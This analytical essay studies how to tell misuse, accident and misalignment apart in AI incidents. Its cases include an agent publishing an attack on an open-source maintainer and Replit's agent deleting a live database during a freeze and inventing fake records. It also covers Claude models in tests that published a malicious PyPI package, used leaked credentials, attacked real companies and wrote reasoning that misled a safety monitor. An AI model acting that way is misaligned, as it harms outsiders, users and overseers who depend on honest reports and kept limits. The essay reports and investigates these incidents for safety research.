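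The claim that no person directed the attack is more useful than Mueller's claim that autonomy is an illusion, because one message from the operator directing the attack would prove it false. Mueller could answer that the anger came from the combative file or from patterns the model picked up in training, and that both trace back to people. They do, but so does everything a model produces. If that is enough to make autonomy an illusion, no incident could ever count as evidence against him.

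Daniel Feenberg, in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argued that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. That seems right. He added that an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can, so any blame belongs to the human. Perhaps it does, but people can be to blame for harm that nobody wanted, as at Three Mile Island. The typewriter comparison also leaves out that an AI agent can research a stranger's past and publish an essay about him while its owner is doing something else.

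A commenter on Shambaugh's blog went further than Feenberg and thought it "incredibly likely" that the human had set out to punish a maintainer for not appreciating the program. This is the opposite error to seeing a machine revolt, because it assumes that an agent's owner must have wanted whatever it did. Suspecting the owner is a reasonable place to start, since owners do want some of what their agents do, and some will hide behind "the AI did it". But treating that suspicion as a rule makes undirected harm impossible by definition. Every agent that attacked somebody unasked would be classed as a malicious owner's tool, and the people who trained the model would have nothing to fix.

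Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator ordered the attack, because he finds both possibilities alarming. If the operator ordered it, targeted harassment has become easy and nearly untraceable. If nobody did, software attacked a person who was in its way. The difference may be small for the next victim, but it is large for anyone who wants to prevent another attack or to cite this one as proof that AI acts against people of its own accord.

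### What the record would have to show

For the matplotlib attack to be misuse, the operator must have asked for it or approved a draft in a message sent before publication, or have written a standing instruction to punish people who reject the agent's code. With such an instruction, the operator would have chosen the victim by a rule, even without having heard of Shambaugh.

Negligence is a form of accident, in which an operator wanted no harm but failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. The operator's own statement already provides much of the evidence for negligence, since it describes an agent with a combative personality, a public blog and orders not to ask permission. The case would be stronger if the operator wrote the combative lines, or had seen the agent quarrel with other maintainers and done nothing. Leaving the agent running for six days after the attack was also poor behaviour,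 but it is weak evidence of what the operator wanted beforehand, because the operator could have been fascinated by the attack without having planned it.

An agent is misaligned only if it went against what its developers intended, and it isn't obvious who the developers are here. Companies trained the models, OpenClaw's makers built the program around them, and the operator supplied the job and at least some of the personality. *Is crabby-rathbun a misaligned agent?*, an essay on a personal site, addresses this with the philosopher Iason Gabriel's classification, which distinguishes following someone's instructions from serving their intentions. It concludes that the agent followed its instructions, thwarted its operator's intention of contributing to science, and violated the widely shared value of not harming people. The first conclusion is doubtful, because the agent had conflicting instructions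 and acted on the aggressive ones. The file told it not to stand down, but also said its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole, a line the essay does not mention.

The history of the soul file would help distinguish negligence from misalignment, and Shambaugh asked for it before the operator came forward. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down", the attack was a foreseeable result of careless configuration. If the agent added that line itself, it was drifting from its original instructions. The agent had instructions to notify its user of any change to the file, so there may have been messages about this too. One could also put the same models through the same rejection with a neutral file. If they still wrote attacks, the operator's wording would be a poor explanation. The cause could well be both a careless owner and a misaligned model.

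Most of this evidence may be gone. The operator has deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). GitHub still has the agent's public activity, which shows what it did and when. The companies whose models it used may have kept parts of its conversations, but the operator switched between several companies so that no single one would see everything the agent was doing.

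## Deciding whether the harm was an error

If nobody wanted the harm, it may have come from an error by the system or its operators. A coding agent may misread an error message and delete the wrong file. Its operators may have given it access it did not need, instructions that contradict each other, or a test environment with an accidental connection to the real internet. An agent that works as designed can still do damage if its operators connected it to the wrong machine, and retraining it would not fix that. A single accident can involve both kinds of error.

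### Where the cause can lie

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from the methods that investigators use in aviation and other dangerous industries. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- **System factors** stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, its training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
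- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could see.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent did. It may overlook something (observation), misjudge what it means (understanding), choose badly (decision-making) or carry out a sound choice badly (execution).

System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, and the error leads to the harm. Ezell and colleagues illustrate cognitive errors with an agent that has to add card payments to a website. It could overlook existing code, fail to grasp that subscribers pay repeatedly, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out the handling of failed payments. Like "wants" and "knows", "cognitive" describes only what the agent does.

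The scheme helps an investigator find causes, but it does not separate error from misalignment. Its category of cognitive errors includes an agent manipulating a user into buying a product when it should be finding one that suits them. If the developers did not intend that, it is misalignment in the sense used here. A failure of observation or understanding usually points to an accident, but a bad decision could be an accident or misalignment.

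Deciding whether a harm was an error takes evidence that the public rarely sees. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the model's full inputs, its reasoning text, its actions and the records of each tool it used. Existing incident databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let instructions hidden in an email extract a user's confidential data. The public information doesn't show whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden instructions from the user's own, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

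### The Replit database

Replit runs a platform on which people build software by telling an AI agent in plain language what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out the agent and posting about it online. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing on the live system is supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that during the freeze the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked at empty query results and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

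Lemkin wrote on X that Replit had gone "rogue", and some retellings went further. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin had recovered the data. The entry also describes the agent fabricating data to cover up the error, whereas The Register's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, lists the fabrication separately, as a database of 4,000 fictional people. NDTV reported that Lemkin did accuse the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, but he was complaining about its programming work over several days.

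The argument that the deletion was an accident starts with how Replit had set up its platform. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit then used one database for preview, testing and production. Programmers routinely wipe and rebuild test databases, but doing so on this platform would have destroyed live records. In his account on SaaStr, Lemkin concedes that his team had never imagined that the test and production databases would be the same. He adds that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only a request typed into a conversation. Richard Bird, a security executive quoted in CPO Magazine, blamed the platform's lack of basic controls as well as the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced fixes consistent with this explanation: separate databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can plan without touching the code.

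The false statement about recovery also has an innocent explanation. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, a rollback also reverses database changes. But Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget, so it may have guessed wrong. A lie would also have had no obvious purpose, because the agent had already reported the deletion and claiming that the loss was irreversible only made it look worse.

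The main argument for misalignment is that the agent repeatedly disobeyed. It had written instructions, and Lemkin reported that it broke the freeze again seconds after he posted a complaint. He also said he had warned it eleven times in capital letters, though accounts differ on what the warnings were about. SaaStr connects them to the freeze, while The Register quotes the remark right after describing the fictional people.

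The fictional people give more reason for suspicion than the deletion does. Deleting the records did nothing for the agent's task, but invented records and reports can make unfinished work look finished. If training had rewarded work for looking finished, the agent could have learned to pursue that appearance, a goal its developers never intended. However, language models also invent things when they gain nothing by it, and programmers have good reasons to fill new applications with dummy data. Judging this would require knowing what Lemkin had asked for and whether the agent presented the people as real.

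The agent's confession, which newspapers quoted widely, is poor evidence for either side. The agent wrote it after the deletion, in answer to an upset user, so it is a plausible story about the deletion rather than a record of what caused it. It is weaker evidence than a chain of thought, which a model at least writes before acting. This agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could recover the data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged what the agent told him if he had known what he later learned.

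Logs and repeated runs could do better. In a method called resampling, investigators re-run a model from a point in a recorded transcript, with the evidence edited, to see whether its actions change. For the deletion, they could test four explanations, more than one of which may be true:

| Explanation | What the logs would show | What re-running would show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lost track of the freeze | The freeze is missing from the model's input, or from its reasoning before the command | Repeating the freeze just before the command prevents the deletion |
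| The agent took the live database for an empty or disposable one | The reasoning mentions an empty or test database | Labelling the database as live prevents the deletion |
| Replit's set-up turned a routine command into a destructive one | The agent's test commands went to the live database | With separate databases, the same command leaves live data intact |
| The agent registered both the freeze and the live data, and went ahead | The reasoning mentions both and sets them aside | The deletions continue even when both facts are plain |

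The fourth result would be evidence of misalignment. The other three would support an accident, though in the third case much of the blame would fall on Replit. Masad promised a postmortem, but the press coverage relies on Lemkin's posts and screenshots and on Masad's replies. On that evidence, the deletion was probably an accident that both the agent and Replit's set-up contributed to. The invented records are harder to explain, and calling the whole episode a glitch would not account for them.

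### A robot that "lost his mind"

A thrashing robot looks much more like an attacker than a coding agent does. In one viral video, a Unitree H1 humanoid robot called DeREK hangs from a crane and suddenly flails its limbs with two handlers close by. Cix Liv, whose team works on remotely piloted fighting robots, posted the clip and wrote that DeREK had "completely lost his mind". VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports that he later gave a more mundane explanation, that his team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground".

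In robotics, a policy is the program that turns sensor readings into movements. If this one had learned to keep a standing robot upright, its corrections would rely on the floor pushing back. With the robot hanging in the air, they would not have the usual effect, and the policy might make stronger and stronger corrections. In the terms of Ezell and colleagues, the main cause was contextual, because people ran the program in conditions it did not suit.

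Liv blames his own team, which makes his explanation more credible. But he isn't the manufacturer, nobody has independently verified his explanation, and he had asked people to make the clip go viral so that he could pay for repairs. Some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

In a similar clip from May 2025, another H1 flails while hanging from a test frame in a Chinese factory. The engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone, according to heise online's *Malfunction*. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) has "Humanoid Robot Attack in China" in its title, but the entry attributes the movements to badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot. Fox News seems to have mixed up the two clips, since it placed DeREK in a Chinese factory too.

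Anyone who calls either event an attack is claiming that the robot aimed its blows at somebody. Engineers could test this by hanging the robot up in the same way with nobody in reach. If it thrashed just as violently, then having people nearby did not cause the thrashing in the video.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

DeREK would presumably thrash every time somebody hung it up and started the same program. Other systems fail one way today and another way tomorrow. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, propose a way to measure the difference. They run the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

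error = bias² + variance

In the simplest version, every run produces a number, and the correct answer is the target. The error is the average squared distance of the results from the target. Bias is the distance from the average result to the target, so it measures what the runs get wrong in common. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average, so it measures their scatter. The variance share, which the paper calls "error-incoherence", is variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, when all runs go wrong in the same way, to 1, when the mistakes have no common direction.

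Suppose the target is 0 and four runs of a model give 4, 2, 4 and 2. Their average is 3, so the squared bias is 9. Each result is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1. The total error is 10, which matches the average of the squared errors (16 + 4 + 16 + 4, divided by 4), and variance makes up 1/10 of it, or 10%. If a second model's runs give 3, −3, 3 and −3, their average is 0, so the bias is 0 and the variance of 9 makes up 100% of the error. The two models make errors of similar size, but only the first model's errors are all on the same side of the target.

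Hägele and colleagues adapted this formula to each task. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about safety-related attitudes, usually running each question at least 30 times. They did this work in the summer of 2025, when these were frontier models, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

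Their firmest result is that the variance share grew as a task took more reasoning or actions, for all the tasks and frontier models they measured. Long tasks also tend to be hard, so they compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer-than-usual reasoning had a clearly higher variance share than shorter runs, although accuracy hardly differed.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The larger ones were better at heading for the right point, but their remaining errors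 were mostly scatter.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In one of their examples, Sonnet 4 was asked a question about being disconnected and switched between the two available answers in almost every run. They picked this question because its variance was among the highest in the set, but it shows how easily a single screenshot could make a model look either determined to survive or indifferent to being disconnected.

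They also cite the Replit story as a failure that seems random. This example is doubtful because nobody outside the company has published repeated runs of the incident. The little that Lemkin reported about repetition suggests the failure was not random, since by his account the agent broke the freeze more than once.

### What critics said about the measure

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence", since it suggests a confused system that can't pursue anything for long. The variance share is only the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance, however large the error is. A highly capable model that rarely fails could have a share near 100%, and a broken model that always prints the same wrong answer would have a share of 0. After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to clarify that they were measuring the make-up of the error, not its size.

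Another objection is that the experiments provide little evidence about misaligned aims. A small model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong has a high bias, but usually because it doesn't know the answer. Critics also thought the paper overemphasized the cases where larger models became more scattered, because in most comparisons by size the share stayed level or fell. The revised summary calls the relationship "inconsistent", which seems fair.

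The result about length drew less criticism, but it may also have a weakness. On some questions, a long argument may be able to make several wrong answers plausible, while a short argument can do so for only one. The answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it.

The most important dispute is about deception. Hägele and colleagues argue that a scheming system would show up in their measure as bias, because it would keep reaching the same unintended result. Critics answer that such a system might behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it. They can both be right, because the measure includes only errors that appear in the runs. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires tasks with a clear target and that it is much harder to apply to hidden objectives.

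### Why a consistent error may be an ordinary bug

The paper equates failures dominated by bias with systematic misalignment, which is too broad for judging an incident because ordinary bugs are consistent too. A payroll program with the wrong tax rate underpays everybody every month. If an agent's manual lists the delete command under "refresh", a careful agent may delete the database in every run because of the manual writer's mistake.

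A consistent error can also come from the training objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from the objective it was trained on and how far that objective departs from what the designers meant. They believe the second kind of departure was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate wherever designers specify the objective badly. Hamilton's imagined drone is an example, since its score left out the operator's authority.

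Scatter across runs does not prove that a failure was innocent. Suppose investigators re-run an agent 100 times and it deletes the live database in 5 runs. They score each run 1 for a deletion and 0 otherwise, with a target of 0. The mean squared error is 0.05. The average score is also 0.05, so the squared bias is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.0475, or 95% of the error. Any act that happens in 5% of runs gets the same share under this scoring, whether the agent slipped or deliberately ignored the freeze. Rare harmful acts will therefore always look like scatter, so investigators still have to read the five transcripts to judge whether the deletions were deliberate.

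Investigators can learn more by changing the circumstances and checking whether the harm still occurs. A bug depends on its trigger, so correcting the manual or lowering the robot to the floor should stop the harm. An aim is more likely to persist, much as the agent in the coin experiment kept going to the old spot. A system that has one will tend to reach the same result by another route when the first is blocked.

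Investigators could test why Replit's agent invented fictional people by giving it some jobs that it can finish honestly and some that it can't, and forbidding invented data in both. If it invented people equally often in both kinds of job, it probably just has a habit of filling empty tables. If it did so mainly when it couldn't finish honestly, and turned to fake reports once the investigators had blocked fake records, that would be good evidence that it had learned to aim at making jobs look finished.

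## Testing whether a system knew it was exceeding its limits: Anthropic's four incidents

Outsiders trying to explain the Replit deletion had little evidence beyond screenshots and the agent's own confession. When Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic had complete transcripts, including the chain of thought, and could re-run the models from any point. It still gave two different explanations within six weeks. On 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic described three break-ins as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it added a fourth case, concluded that the models had been misaligned, and conceded that it had relied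 too much on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

### What the models did

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that all four break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by one outside company, Irregular. The prompts told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards.

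Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the worst. The model's task was to break into a fictional company, and it decided to get in by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, a real public registry from which programmers install most Python software. Mythos 5 spent most of its 1,881-action session trying to publish there, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that examine new packages. One firm's system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that firm's live database.

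Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, had a fictional target with almost the same name as a real company. In four separate runs it made no progress against the fictional company, found the real one online and attacked it. In the most aggressive run it downloaded user data and deleted an account.

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It looked for the target elsewhere, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognising that the company was real.

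The fourth case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

When the first three cases became public, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of their test environment. By Anthropic's account, the internet connection was open, so they had nothing to break out of. The phrase suggests that the models escaped confinement, and it draws attention away from their actual fault, which was what they did to other people's systems once they were online.

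### Why Anthropic first blamed the tests

The July explanation relied on the models' false belief. The prompts had told them that they were offline, and such exercises usually contain realistic details, so a realistic website was no clear sign of the real internet. Attacking a company was also the assignment. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. On these facts Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.)

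This is a good argument if the models genuinely held the belief and acted on it. Someone who smashes a shop window after being told that the street is a film set has made a mistake, and much of the blame belongs to whoever told him. He is more to blame if he saw customers inside, told himself they must be extras, and would have smashed the window whether or not he believed it was a set.

The July report already contained some of the evidence for the second possibility. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. When the security firms' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted actors. Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company's systems and carried on. Yet Anthropic stated as fact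 that Claude "believed" the registry was part of the simulation, although its only evidence was Claude's written reasoning.

By 31 August, Anthropic was attributing the incidents to the models as well as to the tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It named two faults, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but had not settled whether the models knowingly disregarded the signs that their surroundings were real. In September Anthropic called the first fault biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Anthropic also said it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said.

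### Four methods and their weaknesses

Anthropic's investigators began by reading each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. This showed them the model's stated reasons, but a chain of thought doesn't include everything that influences a model.

The investigators also asked the model follow-up questions by cutting a transcript off at a chosen point and inserting a message from a human, as if somebody had interrupted the test. The answers depended on the wording. The model often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?", and the investigators worried that its answers might be biased in other ways too.

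Resampling, which means re-running edited transcripts, could help to settle the Replit case and does not depend on a model's account of itself. But in longer re-runs, another Claude model has to simulate the outside systems, and it can't reproduce them perfectly. The edited transcript also still contains all the model's earlier actions, so the model may misbehave simply because it is continuing them.

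Lastly, the investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. A natural language autoencoder produces a paragraph of English describing that activity at a given moment. Another tool, the template lens, measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word. The autoencoder's descriptions can contain invented details and the template lens only scores single words, so Anthropic counts their results as meaningful evidence when the two agree.

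AI models graded many of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. Comparisons between two conditions are more reliable than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will probably distort both conditions in much the same way.

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, since researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking seems wrong for this question. Both methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, which is what the investigators were trying to find out. The chain of thought had also already misled the company in July. Resampling is better suited to testing whether a belief caused an action, because researchers change the supposed cause and record what happens.

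### What Mythos 5 could recognise

Mythos 5 could usually recognise the signs of a real system, so an inability to do so doesn't explain its mistake. Investigators took each output that the model had received during the incident and showed it, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labelled what it saw as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise didn't address the question.

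The gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias, though. The copies were answering a direct question, while the figure for the run counts only what the model volunteered. The copies also saw the outputs without the prompt's false claim that there was no internet access, which gave the model in the run a reason to think real systems were simulated. Anthropic's false claim may explain some of the difference, but it is a weaker excuse for a model that continued for hours without systematically testing whether its surroundings were real, while doing things that hardly belong in a hacking exercise, such as looking for money.

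It is also implausible that the risk never came up. Investigators stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model, Mythos 5, whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, around action 70, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package, even though the evidence that it was on the real internet had been growing. The figure then jumped to about 40% after the test software condensed the model's record of its earlier work, so the answers also depended on what that record contained.

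Mythos 5 also contradicted itself. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the investigators asked why it was still going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When it admitted some possibility of harm and was challenged in the same way, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That doesn't quite follow, because a belief can change under questioning. The investigators found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

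The model also admitted possible harm more often when the investigators described the answer as a private note that operators would not read, in 27% of answers rather than 13%. This may mean that the model played down its concerns to operators. But the effect is not large, and changes in wording had also shifted the answers in other cases.

### What changed its behaviour

According to the July explanation, Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought everything was simulated. If so, weakening that belief should have made it hold back more often. Investigators re-ran the model from action 67, just before it committed to its plan, adding signs that it was dealing with real systems. It then noted that its target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain the test, in about 45% of re-runs, whether the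 added evidence pointed to a real system, a simulated one or neither. Tests from an earlier point, action 58, also showed no clear effect.

This doesn't show that Mythos 5 would attack a system it was sure was real. A model can write that something might be real and then disregard that possibility. In one re-run, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI was either real or a very complete simulation and went ahead "regardless". When the investigators asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, 17% of its answers acknowledged this with the added evidence, compared with 10% without it, and the error bars overlapped. So the added evidence changed what the model wrote about its surroundings much more than it changed the model's assessment of the harm.

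In another experiment, the investigators added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an imitation. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model wanted to hurt outsiders, or that its behaviour did not depend on whether they were real. But it needed something close to proof before it would change course, and even that may not be enough in other settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model continued in those tests even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test.

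Part of the explanation may be momentum, since the model's own recent activity seems to have outweighed the rule. Investigators inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. With one turn of its own activity in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and with three turns, 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. The model could evidently understand and obey the limit, so neither confusion about the rule nor outright defiance explains its behaviour well. The investigators saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. A similar reminder could easily have been included in the original prompts.

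The evidence from inside the model is weaker. It adds a little to the case but could not support it alone. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called its surroundings simulated, the autoencoder's description indicated that they were real. The template lens found signs of uncertainty slightly more often in such passages than in comparable ones, 11.6% against 8.2%. Both results are consistent with the model having doubts that it did not write down. The autoencoder also described rationalising in 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers, but Anthropic suggests an innocent explanation: the model was writing out an argument for continuing, and the tool may simply have described that text.

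Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the chain of thought described everything as simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about half. Anyone who judges an incident mainly by what the agent wrote at the time could make the same mistake.

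### The other three models

Opus 4.7 treated the target of its attack as real rather than simulated. Its reasoning referred to a real website and real users, and 89% of its follow-up answers confirmed that the company was real. But it wrongly claimed to be authorised in 75% of its answers, and it rated an arrangement between the company and the organisers of the exercise as the most likely explanation. When investigators asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none.

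Resampling supports Opus 4.7's account better than it supported Mythos 5's. Without any edits, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system in about 69% of re-runs. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%), as expected if the model already believed the company was real. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material and changed nothing. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's stated belief does seem to have determined what it did, but acting on that belief was still reckless because the model questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of re-runs.

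The research model put more effort into checking whether its surroundings were real. After losing its target, it used about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and ran its own tests before concluding that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. Some evidence supported this, such as implausibly fast replies. But separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of the real internet, while the model itself had labelled 31% that way. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because the research model was discussing the question at the time. In replays, it reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When investigators suggested that its reasoning was biased, it always admitted at least some bias.

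In July, Anthropic saw this model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. When the investigators replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten further actions, it backed away in only 5.5% of re-runs. It might still have stopped later. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the probability that the model had stopped after *n* stretches would be 1 − 0.945ⁿ, which passes one half at the thirteenth stretch, or about 130 actions. If a model that had carried on through one stretch was more likely to carry on through the next, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but either way, it drew too strong a conclusion from one run in July.

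The research model behaved much better when investigators told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In re-runs starting from the point where it lost its target, it always gave up within four turns. In re-runs starting later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

The early Opus 4.6 had looked for such a way out and found it broken. It tried to abandon the task eight times. It never described its surroundings as simulated, and it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. It raised the possibility that a machine belonged to somebody unrelated in only three passages, about 1%. In follow-up answers it never concluded that this was the case, and it always claimed to be authorised. Anthropic is less concerned about this case,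 largely because the model tried to quit, but its assessment is preliminary. The attempts to quit are good evidence that the model was not determined to win by any means. The operators bear more of the blame here than in the other cases because they gave the model false information and then left it no working way to stop.

### Repeating the scenario with other models

To find out how unusual Mythos 5 was, Anthropic built simulations of the situation. In one, a model faced a capture-the-flag task it could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Another set of tests used ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

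| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Models in much the same situation behaved very differently, so a badly configured test cannot fully explain the incidents. Anthropic stresses that its newest models at the time, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5, which is true, but four other models did better still in the hacking exercise. The company also describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 has the highest rate in its own sandbox figures.

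These percentages don't estimate how often a model would do harm in ordinary use, because an automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke misbehaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also written, correctly, that its surroundings were fake in some way, so the tests can't show what it would do if it believed its victims were real. A later test suggests further improvement. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Mythos 5 misused credentials or files outside its sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios, and the newest models in 0.6 to 1.6%. It also reports that the newest models suspected more often that they were in a test, so this result has the same limitation.

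Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it did find a decision it now regrets. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them partly on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other version, which staff found much more usable. In a later comparison, investigators started from the same half-trained model and gave one branch more of these exercises. That branch averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. If training can reduce the behaviour this much, retraining is part of the remedy, along with better-sealed tests.

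### Whether recklessness amounts to knowledge

Shah and colleagues reserve "misalignment" for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. Recklessness does not obviously qualify, because a reckless driver knows only that he might hit somebody. Anthropic's label doesn't show that a system knew even this much, since a system could have a tendency to press on despite a danger it never noticed.

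Mythos 5 probably did know it was exceeding its limits, in the broad sense that Shah and colleagues give the word "know". They require only that the harm have an intrinsic reason, meaning one that lies in the system or its training. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulated environments, and in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. Anthropic suspects that its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. That habit would be an intrinsic reason, but so would nearly every other learned bias under this broad definition.

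A strict definition would require a model to recognize that it was harming real outsiders without permission, and to do it anyway. Anthropic's evidence does not establish this for any of the four incidents. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it had permission. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route when a message removed all doubt.

It is easier to say whether the models had reason to know. Mythos 5 had the evidence, could interpret it correctly, and had written that the act would be wrong on the real internet. Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company and real users, and could not name anyone who had authorised the attack. The research model's case is less clear, because it investigated the question and some of the evidence was misleading. The early Opus 4.6 had briefly considered that a machine might belong to a stranger, but Anthropic has not studied that case closely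 enough to say much more.

If a model reached a false belief by discounting the evidence against it, the belief is part of the failure and cannot excuse it. One could object that the model did not know the belief was false, and so made a mistake like any other. But by that standard, a system could make any attack count as a mistake by first writing "this is a simulation".

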